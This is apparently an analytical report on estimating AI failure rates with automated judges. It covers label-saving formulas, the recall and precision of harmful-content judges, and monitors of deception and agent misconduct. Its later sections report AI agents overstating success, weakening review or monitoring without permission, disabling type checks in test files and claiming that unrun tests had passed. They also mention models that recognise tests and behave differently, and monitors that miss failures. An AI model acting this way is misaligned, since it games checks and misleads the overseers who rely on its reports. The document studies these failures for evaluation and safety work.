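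Measurements with newer judges are scarce. The correlation of about 0.14 between GPT-5.2's verdicts and human votes in the Chatbot Arena data implies a ceiling of only 1.02. That estimate uses just 49 votes, so the true correlation could plausibly be as high as 0.4, but even then the ceiling would be about 1.2. Individual votes are also noisy because two people often prefer different replies, and no judge can predict that variation.

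Simulations by Arawjo suggest that a judge is worthwhile when ρ² is at least 0.4 and too poor to use when it is below 0.2. These values correspond to ceilings of 1.67 and 1.25. The judge in the worked example just meets the 0.4 threshold, but the two judges in the first section, at 0.10 and 0.13, fall below 0.2. The rule is a reasonable default, but it leaves out costs. If the judge has already marked the outputs for another purpose and each human label takes an expert an hour, a factor of 1.2 may be well worthwhile.

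### When a judge can save more

Judges are most promising for tasks where checking an answer is much easier than producing it. Dorner and colleagues also mention tasks with plenty of data for training a specialised judge, and evaluations of weaker models that companies deploy because they are cheap. In each case the judge can make far fewer errors than the evaluated model.

The appendix to their paper shows that if the judge makes at least ε times as many errors as the model, for some ε between 0 and 1, it can reduce the number of human labels needed by a factor of at most 2/ε. For a judge that makes half as many errors as the model, that limit is 4. To save nine-tenths of the human labels, the judge must make no more than a fifth as many errors as the model. This means agreeing with the human labels at least 96% of the time if the model fails 20% of the time, and at least 99.8% of the time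 if the model fails 1% of the time.

These are minimum requirements, and the actual saving can be well below the limit. Suppose a model fails 20% of a set of programming tasks, and a test suite misjudges 1% of all solutions, with equal numbers of misses and false alarms. The error ratio is 0.05, so the limit is 40. The correlation is 0.97, which gives a ceiling of about 16. With 100 test results per human label, the factor is about 14. This is still a very large saving, so a good test suite can be much more useful than a language model judge that has to solve the problem itself.

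An evaluator can also relax the assumptions behind the optimality theorem. An estimator that uses the text of the outputs, the topic or the judge's confidence can predict the human label better than the verdict alone can. The same kind of ceiling then applies, with the correlation between the human label and the improved prediction in place of ρ. An evaluator can also accept some bias in exchange for precision, as in constrained maximum likelihood, or have humans label some kinds of output more often than others.

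Dorner and colleagues point out that these limits apply equally to crowdworkers whose labels differ from those of experts. If the crowdworkers' majority vote is less accurate than the evaluated model, even an unlimited number of their labels can at most double the value of the expert labels.

### Planning a study from a pilot

An evaluator can use the correlation from a small pilot to decide how many human labels to collect. Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, starts from n*, the number of labels that the study would need without a judge. Write M for the total number of outputs the judge marks, including those that humans also label. Solving Kim's variance equation for the number of human labels gives

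n = n*(1−ρ²) / (1 − ρ²n*/M).

As the number of verdicts M grows, the number of human labels needed, n, falls towards a minimum of n*(1−ρ²). In one of Kim's examples, n* is 200 and ρ² is 0.7. With 2,000 verdicts the study needs 65 human labels, close to the minimum of 60. With 400 verdicts it needs about 92.

An evaluator who expects a failure rate of about 5% and wants a 95% interval with a half-width of one percentage point would need about 1,825 human labels without a judge (n* = 1.96² × 0.0475/0.01²). The table shows the requirement with the judge from the worked example.

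| Outputs judged | Human labels needed | Human labels saved |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 1,290 | 530 |
| 20,000 | 1,080 | 740 |
| 100,000 | 1,050 | 780 |

Going from 20,000 judge verdicts to 100,000 saves only about 35 more human labels, so it is worthwhile only if a label costs more than about 2,300 times as much as a verdict. The first 4,000 verdicts are worthwhile if a label costs more than about eight times as much as a verdict.

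The simple rule that the judge reduces the labels needed by a fraction ρ² can give far too few labels when the judged-only set is small. In one application, Chen, Guo and Li used gene activity to predict the type of pancreatic cells, with a ρ² of 0.97. Without predictions, the study would have needed 785 labels, and the simple rule reduces this to about 24. With only 500 cells in the judged-only set, it would have needed 325. In a study of blood pressure, where ρ² was about 0.25, the requirement fell from 187 labels to between 142 and 149. In a third application, which estimated how common melanoma was in a set of skin images, the requirement fell only from 1,334 to about 1,300, because just 1.8% of the images showed the disease.

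If the evaluator has estimates of the judge's error rates but not of the correlation, a formula converts them:

ρ² = θ(1−θ)(r−a)² / (q(1−q)).

The failure rate in this formula must be the one expected in the new study. With the worked example's recall and false-alarm rate, ρ² is 0.43 at a failure rate of 5% but would be 0.61 in a pilot where half the outputs were failures. An evaluator who used the pilot's 0.61 to plan a study with a 5% failure rate would collect too few labels.

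A small pilot also gives a very uncertain estimate of the correlation. Suppose the evaluator labels 200 outputs in the worked example and finds ten failures. On average, the judge would miss two of them and raise six false alarms, which gives a ρ² of 0.43. By chance, it could easily have one miss and four false alarms, which would give a ρ² of 0.60 and a planned minimum of about 720 labels. It could also easily have three misses and eight false alarms, which would give a ρ² of 0.30 and a planned minimum of about 1,280.

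If the evaluator plans for the optimistic value and the true ρ² is 0.43, the half-width will be about 1.2 points instead of 1.0. The interval remains as valid as any other PPI++ interval with that many labels, because its width comes from the main study's data, not the pilot's. It is safer to plan with a value near the lower end of what the pilot supports. Chen, Guo and Li also found that their planning formulas became less reliable below about 25 labels. In one setting with 20 labels and a very accurate classifier, the formula's estimate of the chance of detecting a real difference was about 10% too high.

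Comparing two models on the same prompts requires a different correlation. For each prompt, the evaluator subtracts one model's human label from the other's and does the same with the judge's verdicts, then calculates the correlation between the two differences across all prompts. According to Chen, Guo and Li, this correlation can be much higher or lower than the one for either model alone. A judge that reliably detects failures in each model may still be poor at telling which of two similar replies is the failure, so the pilot should include outputs from both models on the same prompts.

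## Why the saving disappears when failures are rare or missed

With unlimited verdicts, the label-saving factor is 1/(1−ρ²), and the squared correlation depends on the failure rate as well as on the judge:

ρ² = θ(1−θ)(r−a)² / (q(1−q)).

A judge with a fixed recall and false-alarm rate can therefore triple the value of each human label on one set of outputs and add almost nothing on another. The judge helps least when failures are rare, and rare failures often matter most. *SCARCE* (2026) argues that the safety of AI systems depends on very improbable events, including policy violations by language models.

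### Recall times precision

When failures are rare, ρ² has a much simpler form. Precision is rθ/q, so θ/q equals precision divided by r. Substituting this into the formula gives

ρ² = recall × precision × (1 − a/r)² × (1−θ)/(1−q).

If failures and flags are both rare, and the false-alarm rate is much smaller than the recall, the last two factors are close to 1. That leaves

ρ² ≈ recall × precision,

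and a label-saving factor of about 1/(1 − recall × precision).

Iyanda and Arief (2026), in *Learned Control Variates for Rare Grid-Outage Estimation at Electric Vehicle Charging Stations*, derive this limit for a problem with the same structure. A simulator that needs a lot of compute reports whether a power line will overload on a given day, and a classifier that needs little compute predicts the result from the weather and the load forecast. The simulator corresponds to the human reviewer and the classifier to the judge. Crall (2023), in *The MCC approaches the geometric mean of precision and recall*, proves the equivalent result for any two yes-or-no variables as the number of cases where both are "no" goes to infinity. He also checked the proof with Lean, a program that verifies mathematical proofs. Ecologists already knew the result from comparing where two species occur, since most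 sites contain neither.

For a judge that does better than chance, the approximation recall × precision is never lower than the exact ρ², because the factors it leaves out multiply to at most 1. In the worked example, with 5% failures, recall × precision is 0.46 and the exact ρ² is 0.43, so the approximation gives a factor of 1.84 instead of 1.76. For the cautious judge in the first section, the approximation is 0.134 and the exact value is 0.132.

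### One judge at four failure rates

The table follows a judge with 80% recall and a 1% false-alarm rate as failures become rarer.

| True failure rate | Precision | Agreement with humans | Recall × precision | Exact ρ² | Label-saving factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 97.1% | 0.719 | 0.693 | 3.3 |
| 1% | 45% | 98.8% | 0.358 | 0.351 | 1.5 |
| 0.1% | 7.4% | 99.0% | 0.059 | 0.058 | 1.06 |
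| 0.01% | 0.8% | 99.0% | 0.006 | 0.006 | 1.006 |

At a failure rate of 0.1%, the judge agrees with the human label 99% of the time, but using it saves only about 6% of the human labels. Agreement rises slightly down the table while the saving disappears.

A developer who reduces a model's failure rate from 1% to 0.1% loses most of the saving from the judge, even though the judge is no worse. The same happens when an evaluator moves from a deliberately difficult test set to ordinary traffic. If OpenAI's two harassment figures for GPT-5.5 were true failure rates, the judge in the table would have a factor of 3.5 on the difficult conversations and 1.03 on ordinary traffic.

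These factors assume that the evaluator gives the judge the best weight, which is only about 0.07 at a 0.1% failure rate. Plain PPI gives it a weight of 1. Its variance, according to the formula from Chen and colleagues, is then about ten times that of an estimate from human labels alone at a 0.1% failure rate, and about a hundred times at 0.01%.

PPI++ avoids most of that damage, but it has to estimate the weight from the labelled set. With this judge, the cross-fitted version needs about 350 labels to start beating human labels alone at a failure rate of 1%, 2,700 at 0.1% and 25,000 at 0.01%, according to the exact formula from Mani and colleagues. Each of these labelled sets contains about three failures on average. With fewer labels, using the judge makes the estimate worse, and with more, it can save at most the small amount in the table.

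### False alarms and misses

Low precision and low recall reduce the saving for different reasons. When failures are rare, the share of the human-only variance that remains with unlimited verdicts is approximately

recall × (1 − precision) + (1 − recall).

The first term is the uncertainty about how many flagged outputs are failures, which comes from false alarms. The second is the same uncertainty about unflagged outputs, which comes from misses. For the judge in the table, when the failure rate falls from 10% to 0.1%, the share of the variance left by false alarms rises from 9% to 74%, while the share left by misses barely changes, from 22% to 20%. False alarms therefore cause nearly all of the decline in the saving.

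Suppose reviewers label 10,000 outputs when the failure rate is 0.1%. On average, the sample contains ten failures, and the judge flags eight of them and raises about 100 false alarms. If the sample contains three extra failures, it will usually have two or three extra flags. But the number of flags varies by about ten from sample to sample, mostly because of false alarms, so the evaluator can't tell from the number of flags that the sample contains too many failures, and can't correct for it.

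Iyanda and Arief prove that if the false-alarm rate stays fixed as failures become rarer, ρ² eventually falls in proportion to the failure rate. The saving lasts only if the false-alarm rate falls as fast as the failure rate. A judge with 80% recall needs a false-alarm rate of about 1.1% to achieve a saving factor of 1.5 when 1% of outputs are failures, 0.11% when 0.1% are, and 0.011% when 0.01% are.

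In simulations with outage probabilities from one in a thousand to one in a million, a classifier using a single feature removed about a quarter of the variance, and a stronger one removed about 60%, which are reductions by factors of 1.3 and 2.5. The method chooses training days so that the data still contain enough outages for the classifier to learn from. A language-model judge with a fixed prompt has no such adjustment. Many of its false alarms probably come from harmless outputs that resemble violations, such as a history lesson about a massacre, and these don't become less common when the model being evaluated improves.

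Misses limit the saving even if the judge never raises a false alarm. Setting a = 0 in the formula for ρ² gives an exact factor of

τ = (1 − rθ)/(1−r),

which is about 1/(1−r) when failures are rare. The factor is 1.25 for a recall of 20%, 2 for 50% and 5 for 80%. A judge with 50% recall can tell the evaluator precisely how common the caught failures are, but only human labels can show how common the others are. If half of the failures are missed, half of the variance remains.

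False alarms can only lower this ceiling. Dorner and colleagues prove that, for a judge that does at least as well as chance, ρ² can't exceed either the recall or the share of non-failures left unflagged. The factor is therefore at most 1/(1−r) at any failure rate. The next table combines the two effects for rare failures.

| Recall | Precision 10% | Precision 50% | Precision 90% | Precision 100% |
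|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.02 | 1.11 | 1.22 | 1.25 |
| 50% | 1.05 | 1.33 | 1.82 | 2.00 |
| 80% | 1.09 | 1.67 | 3.57 | 5.00 |
| 95% | 1.10 | 1.90 | 6.90 | 20.0 |

Raising recall from 20% to 95% has almost no effect when precision is 10%, and neither does raising precision from 50% to 100% when recall is 20%. An evaluator who can adjust how readily the judge flags outputs should therefore look at the product of precision and recall. For example, suppose the failure rate is 0.1% and the judge in the table is made stricter. With 50% recall and a 0.05% false-alarm rate, the factor rises from 1.06 to 1.33. If the judge is made stricter still, with 20% recall and a 0.001% false-alarm rate, the factor falls to 1.23, although 95% of the flags are now correct.

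Developers rarely choose a threshold this way. Iyanda and Arief point out that forecasters usually tune a classifier for accuracy or for how well it ranks cases, and neither is the same as reducing the variance of an estimated rate.

### How accurate the judge has to be

The factor-of-two limit applies to any judge that makes at least as many errors as the model has failures, so it is especially hard to avoid when failures are rare. If the model fails 0.1% of the time, the judge has to be wrong less than once in a thousand outputs to have any chance of exceeding a factor of 2. At 0.01%, it has to be wrong less than once in ten thousand, whereas the judge in the first table is wrong about once in a hundred.

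Saving nine-tenths of the labels at a failure rate of 0.1% would allow the judge at most one error in 5,000 outputs.

Meeting these requirements doesn't guarantee the saving. A judge that catches 20% of failures and raises no false alarms makes only 80% as many errors as the model has failures, but its factor is 1.25. Misses alone can never outnumber failures, so when failures are rare, a judge can break the one-in-a-thousand requirement only by raising false alarms.

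Human reviewers may not be this consistent themselves, which creates a further limit. Iyanda and Arief prove that no classifier, however good, can achieve a higher ρ² than

Var(η) / (θ(1−θ)),

where η is the probability of a failure given everything the classifier can observe. For a judge that reads the same text as the reviewers, η is strictly between 0 and 1 only when different reviewers might give different labels. If two reviewers label the same output independently, the limit can be rewritten as (c−θ)/(1−θ), where c is the chance that the second reviewer confirms a failure found by the first. For rare failures, this is almost exactly c.

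If a second reviewer would confirm only 70% of the failures, the saving factor is at most 3.3, even for a judge that reads the text perfectly. At 50%, the limit is 2. The confirmation rate can be that low even when the two reviewers agree on 99.9% of all outputs, because nearly all outputs are obviously harmless. Before trying to improve a judge, an evaluator can have a second person relabel the known failures without seeing the first labels. If that person confirms few of them, a clearer definition of failure may help more than a better judge.

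### Hard cases

A very accurate checker can still save a lot of labeling when failures are fairly rare. Suppose an evaluator puts a secret password in a model's instructions and searches every reply for it. The search catches 99% of leaks, missing only those where the model disguises the password, and raises one false alarm per 100,000 harmless replies. With unlimited verdicts, the saving is a factor of about 50 at a failure rate of 0.1%, 10 at 0.01%, and 2 at 0.001%. With 100 verdicts per human label, the factor at 0.1% is 34. The saving depends on how common failures are compared with false alarms, and this checker has lost most of its value by 0.001%, where the two are equally common.

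The evaluator would also struggle to show that the checker is this good. At a failure rate of 0.1%, a labelled set of 10,000 replies contains about ten leaks, and this checker would catch all of them in about 90% of such samples. A checker with 90% recall would also catch them all in about 37% of samples, but its saving factor is only about 9. Catching all ten leaks would therefore leave the size of the saving very uncertain.

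A judge that misses one kind of failure entirely is harder to deal with. Suppose 0.1% of replies contain harassment. The judge catches the 80% of cases that are in English and misses the other 20%, which are in a language it handles poorly. It raises no false alarms. The saving is a factor of 5 for the overall failure rate, but a factor of 1, or no saving, for failures in the other language, because the judge flags none of them. Adding a second judge that misses the same cases doesn't change either number.

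If developers then use the judge to find failures and fix 90% of the ones it catches, the failure rate falls to 0.028%. Most of the remaining failures are in the other language, so the judge's recall drops to 29% and its factor to 1.4. Fixing the failures it catches has made the judge much less useful for measuring the failure rate.

The corrected estimate stays unbiased in this example, but a single labelled set can still mislead the evaluator. With 10,000 human labels and a failure rate of 0.1%, the evaluator expects two failures in the other language, but about one sample in seven will contain none. In those samples the judge appears perfect, so PPI++ gives an estimate close to 0.08%, and with a million verdicts its usual interval is too narrow to include the true rate of 0.1%.

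A graded score seems to offer a way around misses, because the judge may give a missed failure a higher score than an ordinary output without flagging it. The approximation extends easily to scores. If the evaluator replaces each score with the failure rate at that score, then for rare failures

ρ² ≈ the sum, over all scores, of (share of failures with that score) × (failure rate at that score).

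Suppose a judge sorts a million outputs, including 1,000 failures, into three groups.

| Score | Failures | Non-failures | Failure rate at this score |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 500 | 100 | 83% |
| Middle | 400 | 9,600 | 4% |
| Low | 100 | 989,300 | 0.01% |

This judge ranks outputs very well. The top 1.1% of outputs contain 90% of the failures, and outputs in the middle group are far more likely than average to be failures. But using all three scores, rather than flagging only the high ones, raises the factor just from 1.71 to 1.76. The middle group contains 40% of the failures but adds only 0.4 × 0.04 = 0.016 to ρ², because 96% of its outputs are harmless.

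Using the score is still safer than using a badly chosen threshold. If the evaluator flags both the high and middle groups, recall rises to 90%, but precision falls to 8.5% and the factor drops to 1.08. The middle group would increase the saving much more if it contained fewer non-failures. With 600 instead of 9,600, its failure rate would be 40% and the overall factor would be about 2.4. So ranking missed failures above ordinary outputs increases the saving only if few ordinary outputs receive similar scores. The ranking is more useful for deciding which outputs people should label.

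Recalibrating the score would also be difficult. A random sample of 10,000 labeled outputs would include about six from the high group and four failures from the middle group, too few to estimate either group's failure rate accurately.

### Absolute and relative precision

Whether the lost saving matters depends on how precise the estimate has to be. The table compares an absolute margin of ±0.1 percentage points with a relative margin of ±10% of the true rate, which becomes much stricter as failures become rarer. It gives the number of human labels needed for a 95% interval with each margin. The last column gives the number needed when using the judge with 80% recall and a 1% false-alarm rate, assuming unlimited verdicts and its best weight.

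| True failure rate | ±0.1 points, humans alone | ±10% of the rate, humans alone | ±10% of the rate, with the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 350,000 | 3,500 | 1,100 |
| 1% | 38,000 | 38,000 | 25,000 |
| 0.1% | 3,800 | 384,000 | 361,000 |
| 0.01% | 380 | 3.84 million | 3.82 million |

For a fixed absolute margin, a low failure rate is easy to estimate. An evaluator who only wants to know whether a model fails less than 1% of the time may not need a judge if the true rate is 0.01%. The figure of 380 labels is only nominal, however, because a sample that small will contain no failures about 96% of the time. According to *Safe Start* (2026), plain sampling usually gives an estimate of zero when the probability is very small, so the evaluator can't tell whether the true rate is one in ten thousand or one in a million.

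An estimate of zero is within 0.1 percentage points of both 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million, but the difference between those failure rates can matter. Among 100 million conversations, the first rate means 10,000 failures and the second means 100. To estimate the number of incidents after release, or to check whether a new version has halved the failure rate, the error must be small relative to the rate itself.

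Iyanda and Arief calculate that estimating a failure rate θ to within ±10% of its value takes about 400/θ labeled samples, enough to observe about 400 failures. Using a judge divides the number of labels needed by the label-saving factor, whether the margin is relative or absolute. But a relative margin needs the most labels when failures are rare, which is also when the factor is closest to 1.

As failures become rarer, the number of labels saved rises from about 2,400 at a failure rate of 10% to 13,000 at 1%, 22,000 at 0.1% and 24,000 at 0.01%, but it becomes a negligible share of the total. An evaluator who can collect only a few thousand labels won't get most of the benefit.

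Even a judge whose precision holds up as failures become rarer only reduces the number of labels needed by a constant factor. If that factor is 2, the number still grows tenfold each time the failure rate θ falls tenfold. *Safe Start* notes that some methods for simulating rare events avoid this growth. Importance sampling, for example, draws likely failures more often and corrects for the oversampling, and under suitable conditions the number of samples it needs grows only with the logarithm of 1/θ. A correction based on a random labelled set can't avoid the growth, because the set will contain very few failures however many verdicts the judge provides.

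## How often automated judges miss real failures

Published recall figures for automated judges range from 30% to 98%, and a change in writing style alone can reduce a judge's recall by a quarter. Most of these figures come from test sets in which failures are common, or in which researchers wrote the failures themselves. To measure recall on natural failures, people have to label many outputs that the judge passed. Estimating a recall of about 80% to within ten percentage points takes roughly 60 failures. Finding that many means labelling about 3,000 random outputs at a failure rate of 2%, or about 60,000 at 0.1%.

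### Judges of harmful content

In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) tested four open-source judges that decide whether a model's reply is harmful. They used 100 outputs from JailbreakBench, a public benchmark. Half were harmful, according to a majority vote of three human annotators. They then had a language model rewrite the outputs in other styles without changing the meaning, and new human labels matched the originals at least 99% of the time. The table compares the original outputs with versions rewritten as stories.

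| Judge | Recall, original | Recall, stories | False-alarm rate, original | False-alarm rate, stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 88% | 64% | 22% | 14% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 50% | 30% | 10% | 4% |
| LLaMA Guard 3 | 96% | 98% | 12% | 18% |
| WildGuard | 98% | 88% | 12% | 6% |

WildGuard missed one of the 50 harmful outputs in the original style and six when they became stories. It also raised fewer false alarms, so its accuracy fell only from 93% to 91%, and an evaluator who looked only at accuracy would have overlooked the extra misses. With so few outputs, some of the change could be chance. Even the original 98% detection rate is uncertain, since a 95% interval for 49 out of 50 runs from about 89% to almost 100%. The HarmBench classifier's drop from 44 failures caught to 32 is much harder to attribute to chance.

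Such a shift can badly mislead an evaluator who uses published error rates. On the stories, the HarmBench classifier flags 39% of outputs, although half are harmful. Correcting that figure with the Rogan–Gladen formula, using the classifier's original recall (88%) and false-alarm rate (22%), gives (39 − 22)/(88 − 22), or about 26%, which is further from the truth than the uncorrected 39%. With PPI, the evaluator avoids this error by measuring the judge's mistakes on a sample of the same outputs.

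*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) describes a larger audit, with 6,642 human-labelled outputs. The researchers ran five standard attacks on four open-weight models, using 100 harmful requests. They labelled about a third of the outputs themselves and hired labellers for the rest, counting partial compliance as harmful. By the paper's counts, 1,437 outputs were harmful, or about 22%. (The paper prints the percentages for harmful and harmless the other way round, but it also reports that outputs become less common as the harmfulness score rises, which fits only the lower figure.)

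The main comparison used 2,746 outputs, with equal numbers of harmful and harmless ones for each attack and model. LLaMA Guard 3, the HarmBench classifier and two other judges did little better than chance, with overall accuracies such as 51%, 54% and 59%. On a balanced set, r − a is twice the accuracy minus 1, which gives 0.02, 0.08 and 0.18. In the original-style test by Eiras and colleagues, r − a was 0.84 for LLaMA Guard 3 and 0.66 for the HarmBench classifier.

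The sample in the newer audit was unusually hard, however. To save effort, the researchers had people label only outputs that another judge, StrongREJECT, had flagged. Suppose StrongREJECT flags 1,000 of 100,000 outputs, including all 220 that are harmful. A second judge flags 60% of the harmful outputs and 50% of the harmless ones among those 1,000, but none of the other 99,000. It would look almost useless in the audit. Over all 100,000 outputs, its false-alarm rate is only 0.4%, though just a quarter of its flags are correct.

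The audit is therefore good evidence that judges struggle to tell true flags from false ones, but it can't establish a judge's recall over all outputs. Nobody labelled the outputs that StrongREJECT passed, so the audit can't show which failures it missed. Some of the apparent errors may also come from differing definitions of harm. The labellers counted an output as harmful if the model tried to comply, even if its instructions would not work, whereas a judge designed to look for usable information would not.

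False alarms had a large effect on one common measure, which counts an attack as successful if the judge flags any of its attempts. One attack made up to 10,000 attempts per request. If the judge had a false-alarm rate of 0.01% per attempt and its errors were independent, a model that never produced anything harmful would appear to fail on 63% of requests after 10,000 attempts at each. In one comparison in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, this attack had the highest success rate before the researchers multiplied the rates by the judge's precision and the lowest afterwards. This adjustment doesn't account for failures that the judge missed.

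### Why test results do not carry over to ordinary use

In the previous section, precision fell as failures became rarer, although the judge's error rates stayed the same. Dividing the share of outputs that are caught failures, rθ, by the share that are false alarms, a(1−θ), gives

precision / (1 − precision) = (r/a) × θ/(1−θ).

For LLaMA Guard 3 on the original outputs, r/a is 8, so on a balanced set it raises eight correct flags for every false one, a precision of 89%. At a failure rate of 1%, it would raise about 12 false alarms for every correct flag, a precision of 7.5%. Precision on ordinary traffic would probably be higher, because most everyday conversations are easier to recognise as harmless than the outputs in this test. But an evaluator can't quote the 89% for a set with a different share of failures.

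Recall has no such direct link to the failure rate, because it is a share of the failures alone. It depends on which failures occur. If failures come in several kinds, with shares w₁, w₂ and so on, overall recall is

r = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + …

where r₁ is the judge's recall on the first kind. Suppose a judge catches 98% of blatant failures and 40% of subtle ones. Its recall is 92% on a benchmark where nine in ten failures are blatant, and 57% in traffic where three in ten are. The false-alarm rate is a similar average over kinds of harmless output.

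A balanced benchmark can easily contain too many blatant failures, because its creators have to find or write enough failures to fill half of it, and blatant ones are the easiest to find. Judges may also have trained on the benchmark or on very similar data. Eiras and colleagues note that this may be true of some of their four judges, three of which came out after the test set did.

OpenAI describes a related problem in its account of deployment simulation, the method behind its harassment estimates. Evaluators usually build tests around behaviours they already have in mind, in contexts where those behaviours have occurred before. Models are also increasingly able to recognise tests, and may behave differently in them. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* compares simulated deployment with challenging prompts as ways to predict how often a behaviour occurs in production.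 For behaviours whose frequency had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, simulated deployment predicted better in all four comparisons. But as with the harassment estimate, these comparisons wouldn't reveal errors the judge makes on both simulated and real traffic.

### Monitors of deception and agent misconduct

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) is unusual in giving both precision and recall for a monitor. The monitor reads a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering, and flags cases where the answer misrepresents that reasoning or the actions the model took. OpenAI estimated 81% precision and 84% recall on an internal set of deceptive and non-deceptive conversations. In conversations representative of production, the monitor flagged about 4.8% of responses from the older o3 and 2.1% from gpt-5-thinking.

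The card doesn't give the size of the internal set, the source of its labels or the share of deceptive conversations in it. Without that share, readers can't convert the precision figure into a false-alarm rate. The next table shows how much the missing share matters, assuming that recall and the false-alarm rate are the same on the internal set and for both models in production.

| Deceptive share of the internal set | False-alarm rate | True rate, o3 | True rate, gpt-5-thinking | Precision on gpt-5-thinking |
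|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.2% | 5.5% | 2.3% | 91% |
| 5% | 1.0% | 4.5% | 1.3% | 51% |
| 9% | 1.9% | 3.5% | 0.2% | 7% |

Under these assumptions, failures can make up at most about 10% of the internal set. With a higher share, false alarms alone would exceed the 2.1% of responses that the monitor flagged. If the internal set was instead balanced, the monitor's false-alarm rate on it was about 20%, and its rate in production must be far lower. Its precision and recall in production would then be unknown.

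The evidence that gpt-5-thinking deceives less often than o3 is stronger than the evidence for either model's rate. In every row of the table, the true rate falls by more than the flag rate does. Measurement error could explain the whole improvement in the first row only if recall dropped from 84% on o3 to about 35% on gpt-5-thinking. That is possible if the two models write their reasoning very differently, and OpenAI reports only one recall figure.

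The figure also combines minor and serious kinds of deception. If four-fifths of cases are minor, a monitor that catches 95% of the minor cases and 40% of the serious ones has an overall recall of 84%. That average greatly overstates the monitor's recall on the serious cases, which matter most.

For factual errors, the card reports 75% agreement between its automated grader and human reviewers on individual claims, but doesn't give separate rates for misses and false alarms. OpenAI inspected the disagreements and concluded that the grader tended to find more errors than the humans, so some apparent false alarms may be real errors that the humans missed.

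In a section added in April 2026, OpenAI also compares monitors across 13 evaluations of whether someone can detect misbehaviour from a model's reasoning. Monitors that could read the reasoning did much better than those that saw only actions and final answers. The card summarises performance with g-mean², the product of recall and the share of non-failures left unflagged, r(1−a). This score doesn't vary with the failure rate, so it can't indicate precision. The previous section's judge, with 80% recall and a 1% false-alarm rate, scores 0.79 whether 90% of its flags are correct or fewer than 1% are.

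Developers also monitor the AI agents they use internally. According to GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, OpenAI and Anthropic assess these monitors with synthetic attacks, which are transcripts constructed to contain harmful actions. Recall on these transcripts is informative only if real misconduct would look similar. Anthropic publishes how often its monitors flag the transcripts, but not how many flagged transcripts pass later filters and reach a human reviewer. If a monitor flags 95% of attacks, a filter keeps 80% of those and reviewers escalate 90% of what they see, the whole system catches about 68% of attacks.

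IT Brief UK reports that OpenAI's monitor examined tens of millions of internal coding sessions over five months and flagged every interaction that employees had separately reported. GovAI objects that this means little if employees notice only obvious cases. For example, if employees report only the 100 most obvious of 1,000 failures, a monitor that catches those 100 and a tenth of the other 900 has a measured recall of 100% but a true recall of 19%.

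The monitor raised about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity, many of them from deliberate tests, and none of the highest severity. The absence of highest-severity alerts is reassuring only to the extent that the monitor would have recognised the worst cases. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) similarly warns that seeing no failures in its alignment tests doesn't establish that a model is reliable in other settings.

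*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, from the research group Transluce, covers natural failures. The researchers had Claude Opus 5 judge 8,600 real sessions with coding agents. In the sessions from the public dataset SWE-chat, the judge found severe cases of agents overstating their success in 1.8% and of agents weakening review or monitoring without permission in 1.9%.

The researchers designed their checks mainly to prevent false alarms. They read flagged cases, and a second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, argued against each severe flag and could overturn it. Checking only flagged cases leaves misses uncorrected and may discard some true failures. The researchers also instructed the judge to treat unclear evidence of severity as not severe. The true rates could therefore be higher than those reported, at least under a broader definition of severe.

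The researchers also ran the judge on 100 random sessions while refining its instructions, and compared the results with a small hand-labelled set. At a rate of 1.9%, a random 100 sessions contain about two severe cases, and about 15% of such samples contain none. Even carefully labelling all 100 would tell them almost nothing about recall.

### Test programs as judges of code

A test program flags code when a test fails. It misses any fault that the tests don't exercise, and raises a false alarm when a test checks for something that the task never specified. Its recall can look perfect if the evaluator defines a failure as a failed test, but may be much lower if a failure is code that a human reviewer would reject, perhaps because it is insecure or breaks another part of the project.

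Suppose a team submits 200 changes to a program. The tests reject 60, and reviewers agree with 55 of those rejections. The reviewers also reject 35 of the 140 changes that passed. The tests have 92% precision and a false-alarm rate of about 5%, but only 61% recall.

Automated judges can also miss failures when agents can edit the tests. In one session from the Transluce study, an agent turned off type checking, an automatic check for certain programming errors, in the test files of two directories because that was quicker than fixing the problems. A judge that relied on this check would have recorded a success. Agents also told users that tests had passed when they had never run them, so a judge has to run the tests itself, on copies that the agent can't change.

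### Clustered and shared misses

Judges make more errors on some outputs than on others. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, their accuracy varied by attack, by topic and by the model under attack, and these effects interacted. When the researchers sent undisguised harmful requests, the HarmBench classifier correctly labelled 45% of the replies from Llama 3.1 8B and 58% of those from Gemma 27B. An accuracy of 45% on balanced data means the classifier flagged harmless outputs more often than harmful ones. The classifier could therefore rank these two models wrongly, even though both faced the same requests.

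As one remedy, the researchers suggest a benchmark limited to the 41 behaviours that judges grade most accurately, which raises average accuracy to 70%. This would make comparisons between attacks more reliable. But it would exclude the behaviours that judges grade least accurately, so a low failure rate on the benchmark wouldn't show that a model is safe on those.

Whether a judge misses a failure can also depend on how the failure appears in the text. The Transluce researchers found omissions harder to detect than false statements, because the judge has to check the whole session to confirm that an agent never did something. Almost half of the severe cases of weakened oversight came from one user, whose projects had detailed review rules, so recall measured on those cases would largely reflect the judge's performance on that user's sessions.

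Evidence on model families comes mainly from judges that choose the better of two answers. *A CallM Judge Is a Better Judge* (2026) cites earlier findings that such judges favour longer answers and answers from their own model family. It treats each bias as an error within a group, since a judge can be right on average and still be consistently wrong about one group. A judge that favours its own model family could also overlook that family's failures, but these preference results don't establish that. Neither of the audits of harmful-content judges reports results by language.

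Adding more judges would solve the problem if they missed different failures. Three judges that each catch 80% of failures would together catch 99.2% if their misses were independent, but still only 80% if they all missed the same ones. *A Coin Flip for Safety* provides evidence of shared errors by measuring a judge's accuracy on outputs that three other judges had all misclassified. Independent errors would leave that accuracy unchanged, but it fell from 54% to 17% for one judge, 59% to 30% for another and 51% to 23% for a third.

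These figures include false alarms as well as misses, and the hard sample may exaggerate the overlap. Even so, agreement between judges is weak evidence that they are right. On several behaviours, the four judges were almost unanimous and usually wrong. Their average scores weren't clearly related to the human ratings either.

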